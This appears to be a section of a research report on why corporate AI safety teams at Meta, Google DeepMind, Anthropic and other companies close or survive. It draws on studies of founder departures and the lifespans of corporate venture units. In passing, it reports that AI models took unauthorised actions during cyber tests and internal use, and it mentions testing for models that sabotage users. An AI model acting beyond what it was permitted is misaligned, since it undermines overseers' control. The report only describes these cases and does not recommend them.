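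Meta's Responsible AI team lasted longer. It dated from 2019, according to McKay's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*, and its early leader was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who would run OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2024. He left Meta well before the company split up the team in November 2023, so the team did survive his departure. Most members moved to the division building generative AI (systems that produce text and images) and some to the AI infrastructure unit, according to reporting by The Information cited in Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Meta had already restructured the team once, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. A spokesperson, Jon Carvill, said the company would keep investing in safe AI and that the former members would continue to support responsible development across Meta.

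This counts as an absorption under this report's definition because people and some of the work moved together. Whether the staff kept any independence is less clear. People who check a model for bias from within the division that has to ship it may see problems earlier but find it harder to object. Meta did not say how many of the transferred staff still did safety work full time.

The closure also shows that a company's public statements can give outsiders little warning. In its submission to the UK AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023, Meta (2023) wrote that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI team. News of the split came less than three weeks after the summit. Perhaps the people who wrote the submission did not know the split was coming, or perhaps Meta counted staff in the generative AI division as part of that investment.

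### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on catastrophic risk is its AGI Safety and Alignment Team, headed by Rohin Shah. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), the team was publishing and hiring in July 2026 and had the same head as at its previous general update two years earlier. Its work ranges from reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble to testing whether a model would sabotage its users. Its members had advised more than 70 outside research projects in two years.

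DeepMind's safety work had no single founder, so calling Shah its founding leader would be too simple. Jan Leike did safety research there until he moved to OpenAI in early 2021, and the work continued after he left. It has therefore survived the loss of an early figure, though this is not a clean test of whether a team can survive its founder's exit. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, may matter more to the work's survival than any head of the team. He and Shah both put their names to the company's 2025 plan for developing very capable AI safely (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*). A senior executive like Legg can act as a team's sponsor, securing its budget, staff and access from outside the team.

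The team has kept its leaders, but its position inside Google has changed. The researchers used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because they thought such problems were poor analogies for future dangers. Now they work closely with the Gemini teams to get safety methods into the released product. In mid-2024 the team also did much of the work under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for testing models for dangerous abilities. By July 2026 many teams across Google shared that work. This could protect the policy, since no single reorganisation could remove everyone who carries it out, but it could also make the original team easier to cut. Shah and Farquhar were writing a recruiting post, which would be unlikely to report lost compute.

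Their account came out just before Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run DeepMind from the start, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the restructuring followed delays to new models and several prominent exits. Hassabis became chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge, based in California, with orders to deliver results quickly, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026). If a sponsor matters more than a team's own head, this change is a better test of the safety team than Shah's departure would be, though its outcome is not yet known.

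Google announced that a different group, about 90 people working on AI responsibility, would leave DeepMind in early September and join the global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The group assesses the risks of Gemini, including its possible use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), published on the Russian site iXBT. Employees worried that the group would lose independence and become worse at spotting dangers in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower charity Blueprint for Free Speech, also raised the question of access.

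The move keeps the group together, so it is neither an absorption nor a dissolution. The important questions are when the group now gets to see a new model, and whether its head can still object to a launch in a meeting before the decision is made. Testers outside the laboratory might find it easier to object, because the people building Gemini no longer manage them. But their new managers have to defend Google's products to governments, which might make objecting harder. Neither effect is visible from outside so far.

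### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders still run the company, with Dario Amodei as chief executive, so its safety teams have never worked under anyone else. Whatever their current condition, these teams are censored cases, because it isn't yet possible to observe whether they would survive the founders' departure.

Alignment research has the largest public record of Anthropic's safety work. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger led alignment science and Samuel Marks led a team called Cognitive Oversight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether Hubinger was the first to hold his post. The company's own page on the team, *Alignment*, lists work as recent as October 2026, including a report on things that Claude, its AI model, did without permission during tests and internal use. Anthropic is at least not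 hiding the team, since it publishes its model's misbehaviour, but the page does not show how much compute the researchers get or whether they have ever delayed a launch.

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team lost its first leader when Mrinank Sharma resigned on 9 February 2026. He had joined the company in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. The American Bazaar reported that he had led the team since its launch in 2025, so it was at most a little over a year old when he left. In his farewell letter, Sharma wrote that acting on one's values had often proved difficult during his time at Anthropic. He also described constant pressure to set aside what matters most, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). These complaints about the company's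 priorities are much less specific than Leike's complaint, on leaving OpenAI, that his team was short of compute.

It is unclear who replaced Sharma or whether his former team has kept its staff. This is the most informative case at Anthropic but the worst documented, because reporters covered his resignation widely and paid little attention to the team. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers quit OpenAI in the same week. Reporting the departures together makes it easy to assume that the teams fared the same.

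Another resignation in September drew more attention but had less to do with safety teams. Jacob Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so safety research lost no one when he left. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon did not call the safety work fake but thought it inadequate to the pressure around it.

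Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both still held their positions when Fortune reported their comments. Although the statements are discouraging about alignment, they are a mildly good sign for the teams, because a leader who fears for his budget or his job has reason to stay quiet.

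Most of what followed happened outside the company. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that public attention to AI risk surged and the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken steps to pause training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during cyber tests. Nolan attributes those steps partly to a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asking for ways to slow automated AI development. She also reports that both companies were meanwhile working on more powerful models. None of this shows that an Anthropic safety team gained or lost staff because of Coxon.

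### The record outside OpenAI

| Team | Founded | First leader | Staff and budget | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | around 2017 | Mitchell, with Gebru as co-lead; both out by February 2021 | placed among ten teams; promised growth unconfirmed | outlived both leaders; unknown after 2022 |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | unclear; about 30 staff in 2020 | unclear | about 7 from October 2022 | dissolved, March 2023 |
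| Microsoft, Office of Responsible AI | 2019 | Crampton, in post in 2023 | growing, by Microsoft's account | open in 2023; unclear since |
| Twitter, META | around 2020 | unclear; Chowdhury led from 2021 | lost all or nearly all staff at once | dissolved, November 2022 |
| Facebook, civic integrity | unclear | Chakrabarti; left after the closure | moved to a central group | absorbed, December 2020 |
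| Meta, Responsible Innovation | unclear | unclear | unclear | closed, September 2022 |
| Meta, Responsible AI | 2019 | Candela; left before the closure | most moved to generative AI | absorbed, November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | unclear | several early figures; Shah in post in July 2026 | hiring; compute unknown | open |
| Google DeepMind, AI responsibility | unclear | unclear | about 90 people | moved to global affairs, September 2026 |
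| Anthropic, Alignment | unclear | unclear; Hubinger in post in September 2026 | unknown | open |
| Anthropic, Safeguards Research | 2025 | Sharma; resigned February 2026 | unknown | unknown |

### Hypotheses from these cases

Four of the five closures in the table fall between September 2022 and November 2023, so they should not count as four separate pieces of evidence. Technology companies were cutting jobs in those months, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, they were also racing to put generative AI into their products. Either pressure could have closed several teams that would otherwise have lasted, whoever led them.

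A company cutting costs lays people off, and should do less of it once business improves, whereas a company racing to release products moves safety staff into product groups, and may do so even in a year of record spending. Twitter fits the first pattern. Meta's Responsible AI team fits the second, as does Microsoft's October 2022 reorganisation, although Microsoft later laid off the remaining staff. Google's 2026 move seems to fit neither, since it kept the group together.

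A change of owner may be the most dangerous event for a team, because a new owner has made no promises to it and owes nothing to the executives who protected it. But Twitter is the only takeover among these cases, and Musk's cuts were extreme. Hassabis's move at DeepMind is a weaker test because the team's sponsor changed but its owner did not.

A public dispute seems to endanger leaders more than teams. Google lost Gebru and Mitchell but kept its Ethical AI team, perhaps because closing it in early 2021 would have confirmed what Google's critics were saying. Microsoft's team had no comparable public dispute, and the company closed it with little notice. At Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks publicly endorsed a critic and stayed, but their view of the danger was close to the company's own, so they risked less than Gebru did.

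A second team with an overlapping mandate could make closure easier, since managers can close one group and say that another does the work. Microsoft and Facebook gave versions of this answer, and OpenAI's replacement of its trust and safety division fits the same pattern. But Google and Anthropic also have several safety groups, and their main research teams are still open. Showing that overlap matters would require finding it more often around teams that closed than around teams that survived.

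The role of a founding leader's departure is harder to see in this record than in OpenAI's. Five teams closed. Candela left Meta long before its Responsible AI team ended, Chakrabarti left Facebook after his team had closed, and Chowdhury lost her job along with her staff. The order of events is unclear for Microsoft's Ethics and Society team and Meta's Responsible Innovation team.

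## Does a founder's departure itself raise the risk of closure?

The AI cases cannot answer this question, but studies that followed thousands of other organisations through the loss of a founder give a rough idea of how much damage a departure does by itself.

### Three views of succession

Scholars have argued since the 1950s about how a change of leader affects an organisation. *Survival beyond succession* (Haveman and Khaire, 2004) reviews research that supports three different answers.

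Some researchers argue that succession harms organisations by disrupting routines, interrupting the chain of command and making staff worry about their jobs. In 1963 the sociologist Oscar Grusky described a vicious circle in which poor results push a leader out and the change then makes results worse. On this view, losing a founder should be worse than losing a hired manager, because founders often own much of the organisation and so have more at stake, and because a successor in a young organisation has to redefine jobs that grew up around one person. Haveman and Khaire cite Carroll's 1984 study of newspaper publishers, among other work, for this view.

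Others think succession renews an organization, because a new leader has more current information about the outside world and no part in old quarrels. Advisers often tell entrepreneurs that a fast-growing firm outgrows its founder's abilities, so the founder should hand over to a professional manager.

A third group finds that changing leaders makes no difference. In 1964 Gamson and Scotch reanalysed Grusky's data on baseball teams and found no visible change in performance after a team changed its manager. If the same is true of safety teams, a founding leader's resignation is mainly a sign of the state of the company.

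The German sociologist Max Weber called authority charismatic when people obey a leader because they believe in that person's exceptional gifts. Such authority leaves with the leader unless followers turn it into routine, with defined offices, written rules and an accepted way of choosing the next leader. *Organizational Ghosts*, by Bednar and Brown, summarises a 1986 study in which Trice and Beyer compared two organisations that faced this task. Alcoholics Anonymous had built its founder's values so thoroughly into its procedures that his death had "only scant effects" on its activities. At the National Council of Alcoholism, the successor weakened the founder's influence, and conflict followed.

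If an executive granted a safety team its budget because he trusted the researcher leading it, the next head of the team may have to make the case for it again. Written rules, such as those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, apply whoever is in charge.

### Founding editors and their magazines

Haveman and Khaire tested how losing a founder affected American magazines. These magazines resembled safety teams in some ways: most were small, many did not last long, and some existed to promote a cause, such as a religious doctrine or the abolition of slavery.

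Haveman and Khaire used 81 histories, checklists and other sources to assemble records on 2,593 magazines founded between 1741 and 1860. They followed each one until it closed or until 1860, which gave 16,640 yearly records and 2,040 closures, or about 12 closures per 100 magazine-years. They treated magazines still in print in 1860 as censored and did not count mergers as closures. A total of 256 magazines lost a founding editor, who decided what to print, and 241 lost a founding publisher, who looked after money and printing.

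Their model estimates r(t), the hazard rate of closure at age t:

r(t) = exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + a(t))

Each x is a fact about the magazine in that year, such as whether it was in a city or had lost its founding editor, and a(t) is the effect of age. Because the sum is inside an exponential, raising an x by one unit multiplies the closure rate by e^b. The coefficient for a founding editor's exit is 0.553, so the exit multiplies the rate by e^0.553, or about 1.7. A magazine with the average risk of 12 closures per 100 years would have a risk of about 21 per 100 years after its founding editor left.

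The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.224 that gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.1 to 2.7. The coefficient for a founding publisher is 0.349, a ratio of 1.4, and is not statistically significant. The gap between the two estimates is well within the margin of error, so the data do not support Haveman and Khaire's conclusion that editors matter more than publishers.

They expected the loss of a founder to do most harm where the founder's convictions were strongest, because an equally committed successor would be hard to find. To measure conviction, Khaire counted words such as "fervor", "doctrine" and "emancipation" in the opening statements of 120 magazines. She then classed whole types of magazine as highly ideological (religious and social reform), moderately ideological (political, women's and children's) or weakly ideological (the rest, such as medical and literary).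 In the model, each step up this scale multiplies the effect of an editor's exit by about 1.5, so an exit would do more than twice as much harm at a highly ideological magazine as at a weakly ideological one.

It is unclear which end of the ideology scale is high. The label in the results table gives 1 as high and 3 as low. If that is right, the positive coefficient means that losing an editor hurt the least ideological magazines most, the opposite of what Haveman and Khaire conclude. They also write that ideological magazines lived longer, and the sign of the coefficient for that effect fits only if 3 means high. The most likely explanation is that somebody reversed the label. The score also rises with affiliation to a church, college or learned society, which weakly supports this explanation because churches would sponsor religious magazines, though medical societies had journals too.

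The effect of losing a founder who was both editor and publisher is uncertain for a similar reason. Haveman and Khaire write that such a founder's exit was not especially harmful, but they cite the coefficient for holding both posts, not the one for leaving both. The latter is 0.565, a ratio of about 1.8, and the table marks it as significant. They also report that this effect was stronger in ideological magazines, which again depends on the scale.

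Support from an outside body might soften the loss of a founder. Magazines affiliated with a church, college or society closed at a rate about 37 per cent lower than others, but it is doubtful that affiliation specifically helped them survive a founding editor's departure. Haveman and Khaire found no significant effect of this kind across all magazines. Among ideological magazines they found one with a P-value below 0.06, where the usual threshold for significance is 0.05. That figure seems to come from a test that looks for an effect in one direction only. A test that allows for both directions gives about 0.10.

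The main result has two other oddities. First, the simple correlation between a founding editor's exit and closure is −0.004, so magazines that had lost their editor closed about as often as the rest. The ratio of 1.7 appears only after the model adjusts for age, location and other conditions, yet editors' exits barely correlate with the conditions listed in the correlation table. Second, adding predictors to a model of this kind cannot worsen its best fit to the same records, but the reported fit worsens at several steps. Either the reported figures contain errors or the models used different records.

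Given these problems, the 1.7 is weak support for the succession-crisis view, and the result on ideology is a hypothesis, though one that would matter a great deal for safety teams if it is right. The records also don't show why editors left. Haveman and Khaire recorded each exit before the year in which they looked for a closure, so the exits did come first. But the order would be the same if an editor quit in the autumn because subscriptions were falling and the publication closed in the spring.

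### When the founder dies

Founders may leave because their business is failing. To avoid this problem, researchers study founders who died young. These deaths are rarely a response to a failing business, so the firms affected should otherwise resemble firms whose founders survived.

Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, used US Census records on companies founded between 1990 and 2015. They matched about 25,000 start-ups that lost a member of their first-year team with similar start-ups that did not. Firms that lost a founder were 26 percentage points more likely than their matches to have closed a year later and 24 points more likely after five years, so almost all the extra closures came in the first year. When an early employee died, the gap was only 2 to 4 points.

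Haveman (1993), in *Ghosts of Managers Past*, found that a change of manager raised the closure rate of small organisations, but the effect faded with time. If safety teams behave the same way, most of the extra risk comes in the year after a founding leader leaves.

Not all of this effect would apply to a safety team. When a sole proprietor dies, the business loses its owner as well as its manager, and the heirs may close it. Choi and colleagues' coefficients imply that a founder's death cut employment by about 34 per cent in sole proprietorships and 20 per cent in corporations, counting closed firms as having no staff. The head of a safety team owns nothing that the team needs, so the lower figure is the better guide. However, the small size of safety teams would make the effect larger. The same coefficients imply a fall of about 28 per cent where five or fewer of the first-year team remained,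 and 11 per cent where more did.

In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide examined nearly 1,500 deaths and also found large, lasting damage, mainly through closure in small start-ups and slower growth in larger ones. They attribute the harm to losing what the particular entrepreneur brought to the firm rather than to the upheaval of changing leaders. If that holds elsewhere, careful handover plans can limit the damage but not remove it.

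Research output can also fall after a founder leaves, even if the team stays open. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators had lived. The co-authors' quality-adjusted publications fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The fall was steeper for those who worked on closely related ideas, but no steeper for co-authors of stars well connected to the main funding agency. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas rather than a patron. But the co-authors were professors with their own posts and grants, whereas members of an alignment team whose head also negotiated for its compute would lose a patron too.

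A founder's death also seems to make firms more rigid. Minjae Kim and Daniel Kim's *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, a study of 33,000 start-ups, found that those that lost a founder were less likely to change their location or industry, particularly in a recession. The size of the effect is uncertain. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* puts the drop at about 24 per cent, while Knowledge at Wharton puts it at about 50 per cent. The study did not measure survival, but AI companies reorganise often, and a safety team that cannot redefine its job afterwards may look dispensable.

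### When investors replace the founder

Research on replaced founders suggests the opposite. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, collected data on 11,929 venture-backed companies, about 15 per cent of which replaced a founder. In a simple comparison, these companies were less likely to go public or be sold. But investors may replace founders because a company is in trouble, and founders may leave because they see poor prospects.

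Ewens and Marx needed something that made replacement more or less likely without otherwise affecting a company's prospects, so they used changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. Fourteen states tightened or loosened these laws at different times. Where the laws became stricter, investors had more trouble hiring an outside executive, and founders were more likely to stay. Using only the replacements that these legal changes encouraged or prevented, they found that replacing a founder made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely.

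The simple comparison therefore had the wrong sign. This is the clearest evidence in the literature that a bad outcome after a founder leaves need not result from the departure. It may also explain why the studies of deaths and replacements disagree. A death removes the founder at a random time, with nobody ready to take over, while the replacements that Ewens and Marx isolate happened because a suitable successor was available. Perhaps the damage comes mostly from losing a founder without a successor. This would fit OpenAI's Safety Systems, which twice had an experienced insider ready, and its trust and safety division, which never found a new head.

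Their method works only if non-compete laws affect start-ups solely through the supply of replacement executives. But the same laws influence whether ordinary engineers can leave, which might change a company's prospects directly. A listing or a sale measures success for investors, and replacing the founder could raise the chance of a sale while ending the work the founder cared about.

### What is different about a safety team

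A safety team has no revenue of its own, so it closes when an executive decides to stop paying for it, even in a year of record sales, rather than when its money runs out, as a magazine or start-up does. Losing a leader will not bankrupt the team, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue can easily keep twelve people on until it finds a new head.

A founder's departure can make executives more willing to close the team. While a well-known researcher leads a team, closing it risks a public resignation. After the researcher has resigned, the company has already suffered that harm, so closing the team does less further damage. But a highly public departure could also protect the team for a while, as it may have done for Google's Ethical AI team.

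A safety team might be better compared to a job inside a large employer than to a magazine, since neither the team nor the job has its own revenue. *The Lives and Deaths of Jobs* uses a quarter-century of personnel records from non-academic staff at one large public employer in the United States, and argues that a job is more likely to survive when other jobs depend on it. If the same holds for safety teams, a founder's exit would matter less when product groups cannot launch without the team's report.

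Team members can also follow their leader out, as happened when OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), which also uses US Census data, finds that a founder's death makes staff more likely to leave, especially in older and larger start-ups and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. Studies of founder deaths probably understate the loss of staff from safety teams, because a leader who moves to a rival can take colleagues along.

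Evidence from founders' deaths also doesn't cover leaders who quit because their team has already lost support. This may be the usual case for safety teams. The head of a safety team knows the budget before outsiders do, can work elsewhere, and may see resignation as the last useful protest.

### Cause or symptom

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Of 200 safety teams, half have lost the support of senior executives. A team with support has a 10 per cent chance of closing within a year, and a team without it has a 40 per cent chance. Leaders leave 10 per cent of the supported teams and 50 per cent of the others. In this example, a leader's departure has no effect on whether a team closes.

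| | Leader left | Leader stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Support intact | 10 teams, 1 closed | 90 teams, 9 closed |
| Support withdrawn | 50 teams, 20 closed | 50 teams, 20 closed |
| All teams | 60 teams, 21 closed (35%) | 140 teams, 29 closed (21%) |

Overall, teams whose leader left closed 1.7 times as often as the others, the same ratio that Haveman and Khaire found for magazines that lost a founding editor. Within each row, teams closed equally often whether or not their leader left. Outsiders would usually miss this because they rarely know which teams had lost support.

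The order of events can also help show whether a leader's departure contributed to a closure. Suppose two invented teams of 20 people, P and Q, both lose their leader in June and close in December. Team P had already shrunk to nine people in March, so the departure cannot have caused that loss and was probably a response to it, although it may have brought the closure forward. Team Q still had all its staff in June and shrank to nine by September, so the departure could have contributed to both the loss of staff and the closure.

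How Team Q lost those people matters too. If they resigned and the company advertised their jobs, they were probably following their leader, and the company could address that by keeping staff. If the company transferred them and left their posts empty, an executive was probably using the leader's departure to wind the team down, and the team would need someone senior to defend it.

Researchers need the dates when companies made decisions, not when they announced them. A leader who learns in May that the company will cut the team in July may resign in June, so to outsiders the departure seems to come first. Internal memos, court records and interviews years later can correct the order, but press coverage from the week of the resignation usually cannot. Leike's account of Superalignment is one of the few pieces of direct testimony about the order of events at an AI company.

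The best evidence would come from leaders who left for reasons unrelated to the team, such as illness or a family move. They would be the closest equivalent to the founders in the death studies, and a researcher could compare their teams with similar ones whose leaders stayed. Reassignments are less useful because a company that plans to keep a team has good reason to arrange the move carefully. OpenAI, for example, moved the first head of Preparedness to other work in 2024, and the team carried on.

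### Why a dozen closures are too few

The cases in the previous two sections include about ten closures, counting Preparedness, and a fuller search might raise that to a dozen. That is probably too few to fit a model like Haveman and Khaire's, with a predictor for each condition that might matter.

The effect of even one predictor would be hard to estimate. In a simple comparison of two closure rates, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is about √(1/m + 1/n), where m and n are the numbers of closures in the two groups. Suppose six teams closed after their founder had left and six while the founder was still there. The standard error would be √(1/6 + 1/6), or 0.58. If the estimated closure rate were 1.7 times as high after a founder left, the 95 per cent range for that ratio would run from 0.55 to 5.3, so the data would be compatible with departures roughly halving the risk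 of closure or multiplying it by about five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.7, a researcher would need about 100 closures, even if they were split evenly between the groups.

Haveman and Khaire had 2,040 closures, but their standard error was 0.224 because only a small minority of their magazines had lost a founding editor. The size of the smaller group limits what such a study can detect.

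Adding predictors makes the estimates less reliable. Possible predictors of a safety team's closure include a departed founder, a senior sponsor, a role in product launches, a change of owner, a rival team with the same job, team size, team age and a recent loss of compute. Eight predictors with two values each allow 256 combinations, so with a dozen closures, most combinations would have none. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per predictor, so a dozen closures would support only one predictor. If no team with a role in launches had closed, the model would estimate that role's protective effect as infinite. Testing the eight predictors separately at the usual 5 per cent threshold would not help much, because the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in three.

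The closures aren't independent either, since about half were at one company and most of the others happened within the same 14 months. A dozen closures like these provide less evidence than a dozen spread across many companies and years.

For now, a dated history of each team is more useful than a regression. Most of the useful evidence would come from four dates: when the team last had its full staff and compute, when executives decided to change that, when the leader decided to leave, and when the company closed the team. Outsiders usually know only when the team closed and when the leader announced the departure.

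## How long do comparable corporate units last, and what closes them?

About ten AI safety teams have closed, but it is hard to judge whether that is many without knowing how often companies close similar units. The best records are of corporate venture units, which large companies set up to invest in start-ups or to build new businesses from their own employees' ideas. Companies have opened and closed hundreds of them since the 1960s, enough for researchers to measure how long they last and look for reasons they close.

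### Why venture units are comparable, and where they differ

A venture unit, like a safety team, is a small group that spends its parent's money on work outside the main business and takes years to produce results. Hill and Georgoulas (2016), in *Internal Corporate Venturing*, reviewed 131 articles on ventures inside companies. They cite a 1979 study by Biggadike, which found that 68 ventures launched by 35 of the largest American companies took eight years on average to become profitable.

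Few parent companies give a venture eight years. *Ambidexterity and Survival in Corporate Venture Units* (Hill and Birkinshaw, 2014) cites research that large-company chief executives stay six years on average, so a venture that needs eight will often answer to someone who did not approve it. Safety teams can also get less time than they need. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to reach its goal and dissolved it after ten months.

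The comparison is also weaker because a venture unit owns things its parent can sell. Lucent Technologies, a telecoms equipment maker, created a New Ventures Group to make money from inventions at its Bell Labs. The group won praise in January 2000 as a model of its kind. Two years later, after the telecoms market had collapsed, Lucent sold 80 per cent of its interest to a British investment firm, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Internal Corporate Venturing Cycles*. An AI company that no longer wants a safety team has nothing to sell, so it can only absorb the team, dissolve it or let it shrink.

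A venture unit also eventually produces a financial result, good or bad. A safety team succeeds by preventing accidents, which its head cannot show as a result in a budget request.

Executives also have a motive to close a safety team that they lack with a venture unit, because a safety team can hold up a launch, whereas a disappointing venture unit only wastes money. But stronger models make safety work more necessary, and a company that closes its safety team can lose staff and public trust. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so safety teams could close at a higher or lower rate than venture units.

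### How long venture units last

*The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (Ma) traces 381 units that publicly traded American companies launched between 1980 and 2006 to invest in start-ups. Ma left out units run by banks and insurers. The paper also does not cover central research laboratories, which would be a closer match for a long-term alignment team because both do science that may never reach a product. If a company did not disclose when its unit closed, Ma used the date of the unit's last investment, which makes some units look shorter-lived than they were.

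| Length of life | Units | Share of closed units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or less | 151 | 46% |
| 4 to 6 years | 52 | 16% |
| 7 to 9 years | 38 | 12% |
| 10 years or more | 88 | 27% |
| All closed units | 329 | 100% |
| Still active in March 2015 | 52 | not counted |

The closed units lasted a median of about four years and an average of about six. The average is higher because more than a quarter of them lasted ten years or longer.

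Both figures leave out the 52 units that were still investing, whose full lifespans were not yet known. Each had already lasted at least six years, so including them raises the median to five years.

Venture units closed fastest when they were young. With the 52 active units included, about 15 per cent of the surviving units closed in each of the first three years, and about 8 per cent in each of the next three. Units may become less likely to close as they build a record and win allies. Or companies may close their weakest units first, so the older ones were stronger from the start.

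Ma also found that units lasting eight years typically went four consecutive years without a new investment. Anyone checking during that gap could have recorded the unit as closed. OpenAI's Preparedness team had a similar but shorter gap, with no named head from April 2025 until February 2026.

### Is ten months unusually short?

These lifespans provide a base rate, the share of comparable units that would have closed by a given age. The simplest version assumes a hazard rate that is the same at every age. If half of all units close within four years, half of the remainder close within the next four, and the share closed after t years is:

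1 − 0.5^(t/4)

This works out at about 16 per cent of surviving venture units closing each year. At that rate, about 13 per cent would have closed within the ten months that Superalignment lasted, and 21 per cent within the 16 months that Mission Alignment lasted. If Preparedness closed after 33 months, as the Financial Times reported, the figure for its age is 38 per cent.

The closure rate is not quite constant, since Ma's units closed at a higher rate when young, but the error from assuming it is constant is small at these ages. At the 15 per cent a year that Ma's figures imply for the first three years, 13 per cent of units would close within ten months and 20 per cent within 16 months.

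The choice of comparison group matters much more. Hill and Birkinshaw cite an average life of only 2.2 years for venture units in the wave that ended with the dotcom crash. That wave might be the better comparison because AI companies are also in an investment boom.

| Assumption | Closed by 10 months | Closed by 16 months | Closed by 33 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 5 years (active units included) | 11% | 17% | 32% |
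| Median of 4 years (closed units only) | 13% | 21% | 38% |
| Average of 2.2 years (dotcom wave) | 32% | 45% | 71% |

A ten-month life is therefore short but not extraordinary. If each of ten teams had a 13 per cent chance of closing within ten months, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one would do so. People remember the team that closed and rarely ask how many similar teams were running at the time.

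OpenAI's four safety teams with usable dates had existed for about 7.6 team-years between them. If they closed as often as venture units, the same four-year median would imply about 17 closures per 100 team-years, or 1.3 expected closures. OpenAI had two, or three counting Preparedness. At that rate, two or more closures would happen by chance about 38 per cent of the time, and three or more about 15 per cent of the time. Four teams are too few to distinguish this closure rate from one twice as high.

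A quick closure is therefore weak evidence that a company has turned against safety work. But the 13 per cent base rate isn't evidence that the company supported its team either, because it covers every early closure, including those of units whose parents had lost interest or cut their budgets. A company that closes safety teams at the same rate may be neglecting them about as much as other companies neglect their venture units.

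The calculation also cannot show why a particular team closed. For Superalignment, Leike's statement that the team had been short of compute is better evidence than any figure in the table.

### Closure when the need has passed

Ma tested three explanations for why companies set up venture units. Managers might want to expand what they control, or companies might want either financial returns or a way to learn from start-ups when their own research is going badly. Each explanation makes different predictions about when a company opens a unit, what the unit buys and when it closes.

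Companies tended to open venture units after their own research weakened. A drop of one standard deviation in a company's patent applications raised its chance of opening a unit by about 26 per cent, and a similar drop in how often other inventors cited its patents raised it by about 34 per cent. The units then favoured start-ups in a related field that drew on knowledge the parent company lacked, and parent companies began citing those start-ups' patents only after investing.

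Companies closed the units once their own research had recovered. The main predictor in Ma's closure model, which is of the same general kind as Haveman and Khaire's model for magazines, is the change in patenting since the unit opened. The coefficient on the logarithm of patent applications is 0.355, so a doubling of applications is associated with a closure rate about 28 per cent higher, and a doubling of citations with a rate about 21 per cent higher.

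The success of a unit's investments made no visible difference to how long it lasted. Of the start-ups whose fate was known, 57 per cent went public or were sold, both for units that lasted three years or less and for those that lasted ten or more. Ma concludes that the units were temporary from the start and that companies closed them when they had done their job.

The finding about closures is less certain than the one about openings. The model of openings compares companies in the same industry and year, but the closure model lists only company characteristics as controls. Many units opened in the boom of the late 1990s and faced the crash soon afterwards. If patent counts were still rising when the crash forced companies to cut costs, the closure model could attribute closures to recovered research when the crash had caused them.

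Whether Ma's result applies to a safety team depends on the need its company founded it to meet. If the company wanted to control very powerful future systems, that need has not passed, and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment without having solved the problem. But a company may also found a safety team to reassure employees, customers or governments. That need rises and falls with public attention, and the team could become dispensable when attention moves on, unless a law or public commitment renews the demand. Ma's result would then apply even though the technical danger was growing. No AI company has published its reasons for founding and closing a team in enough detail to test this.

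Corporate venturing as a whole also comes in waves. Hill and Georgoulas write that a quarter of the 500 largest American companies started formal programmes in the first wave, mostly around 1970, and abandoned them in the late 1970s. Burgelman and Välikangas argue in MIT Sloan Management Review that a company's commitment to venturing depends on how much uncommitted money it has and how much growth it expects from its main business.

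| | Main business expected to grow well | Main business expected to grow too slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Spare money | ventures are orphans with no real home | an all-out drive into ventures |
| Little spare money | ventures look irrelevant | a desperate search for ventures |

In this scheme, a venture unit can lose managers' support without doing anything wrong. Managers who launched an all-out venture drive when the main business looked weak may treat the unit as irrelevant once sales pick up and the money has gone to other projects.

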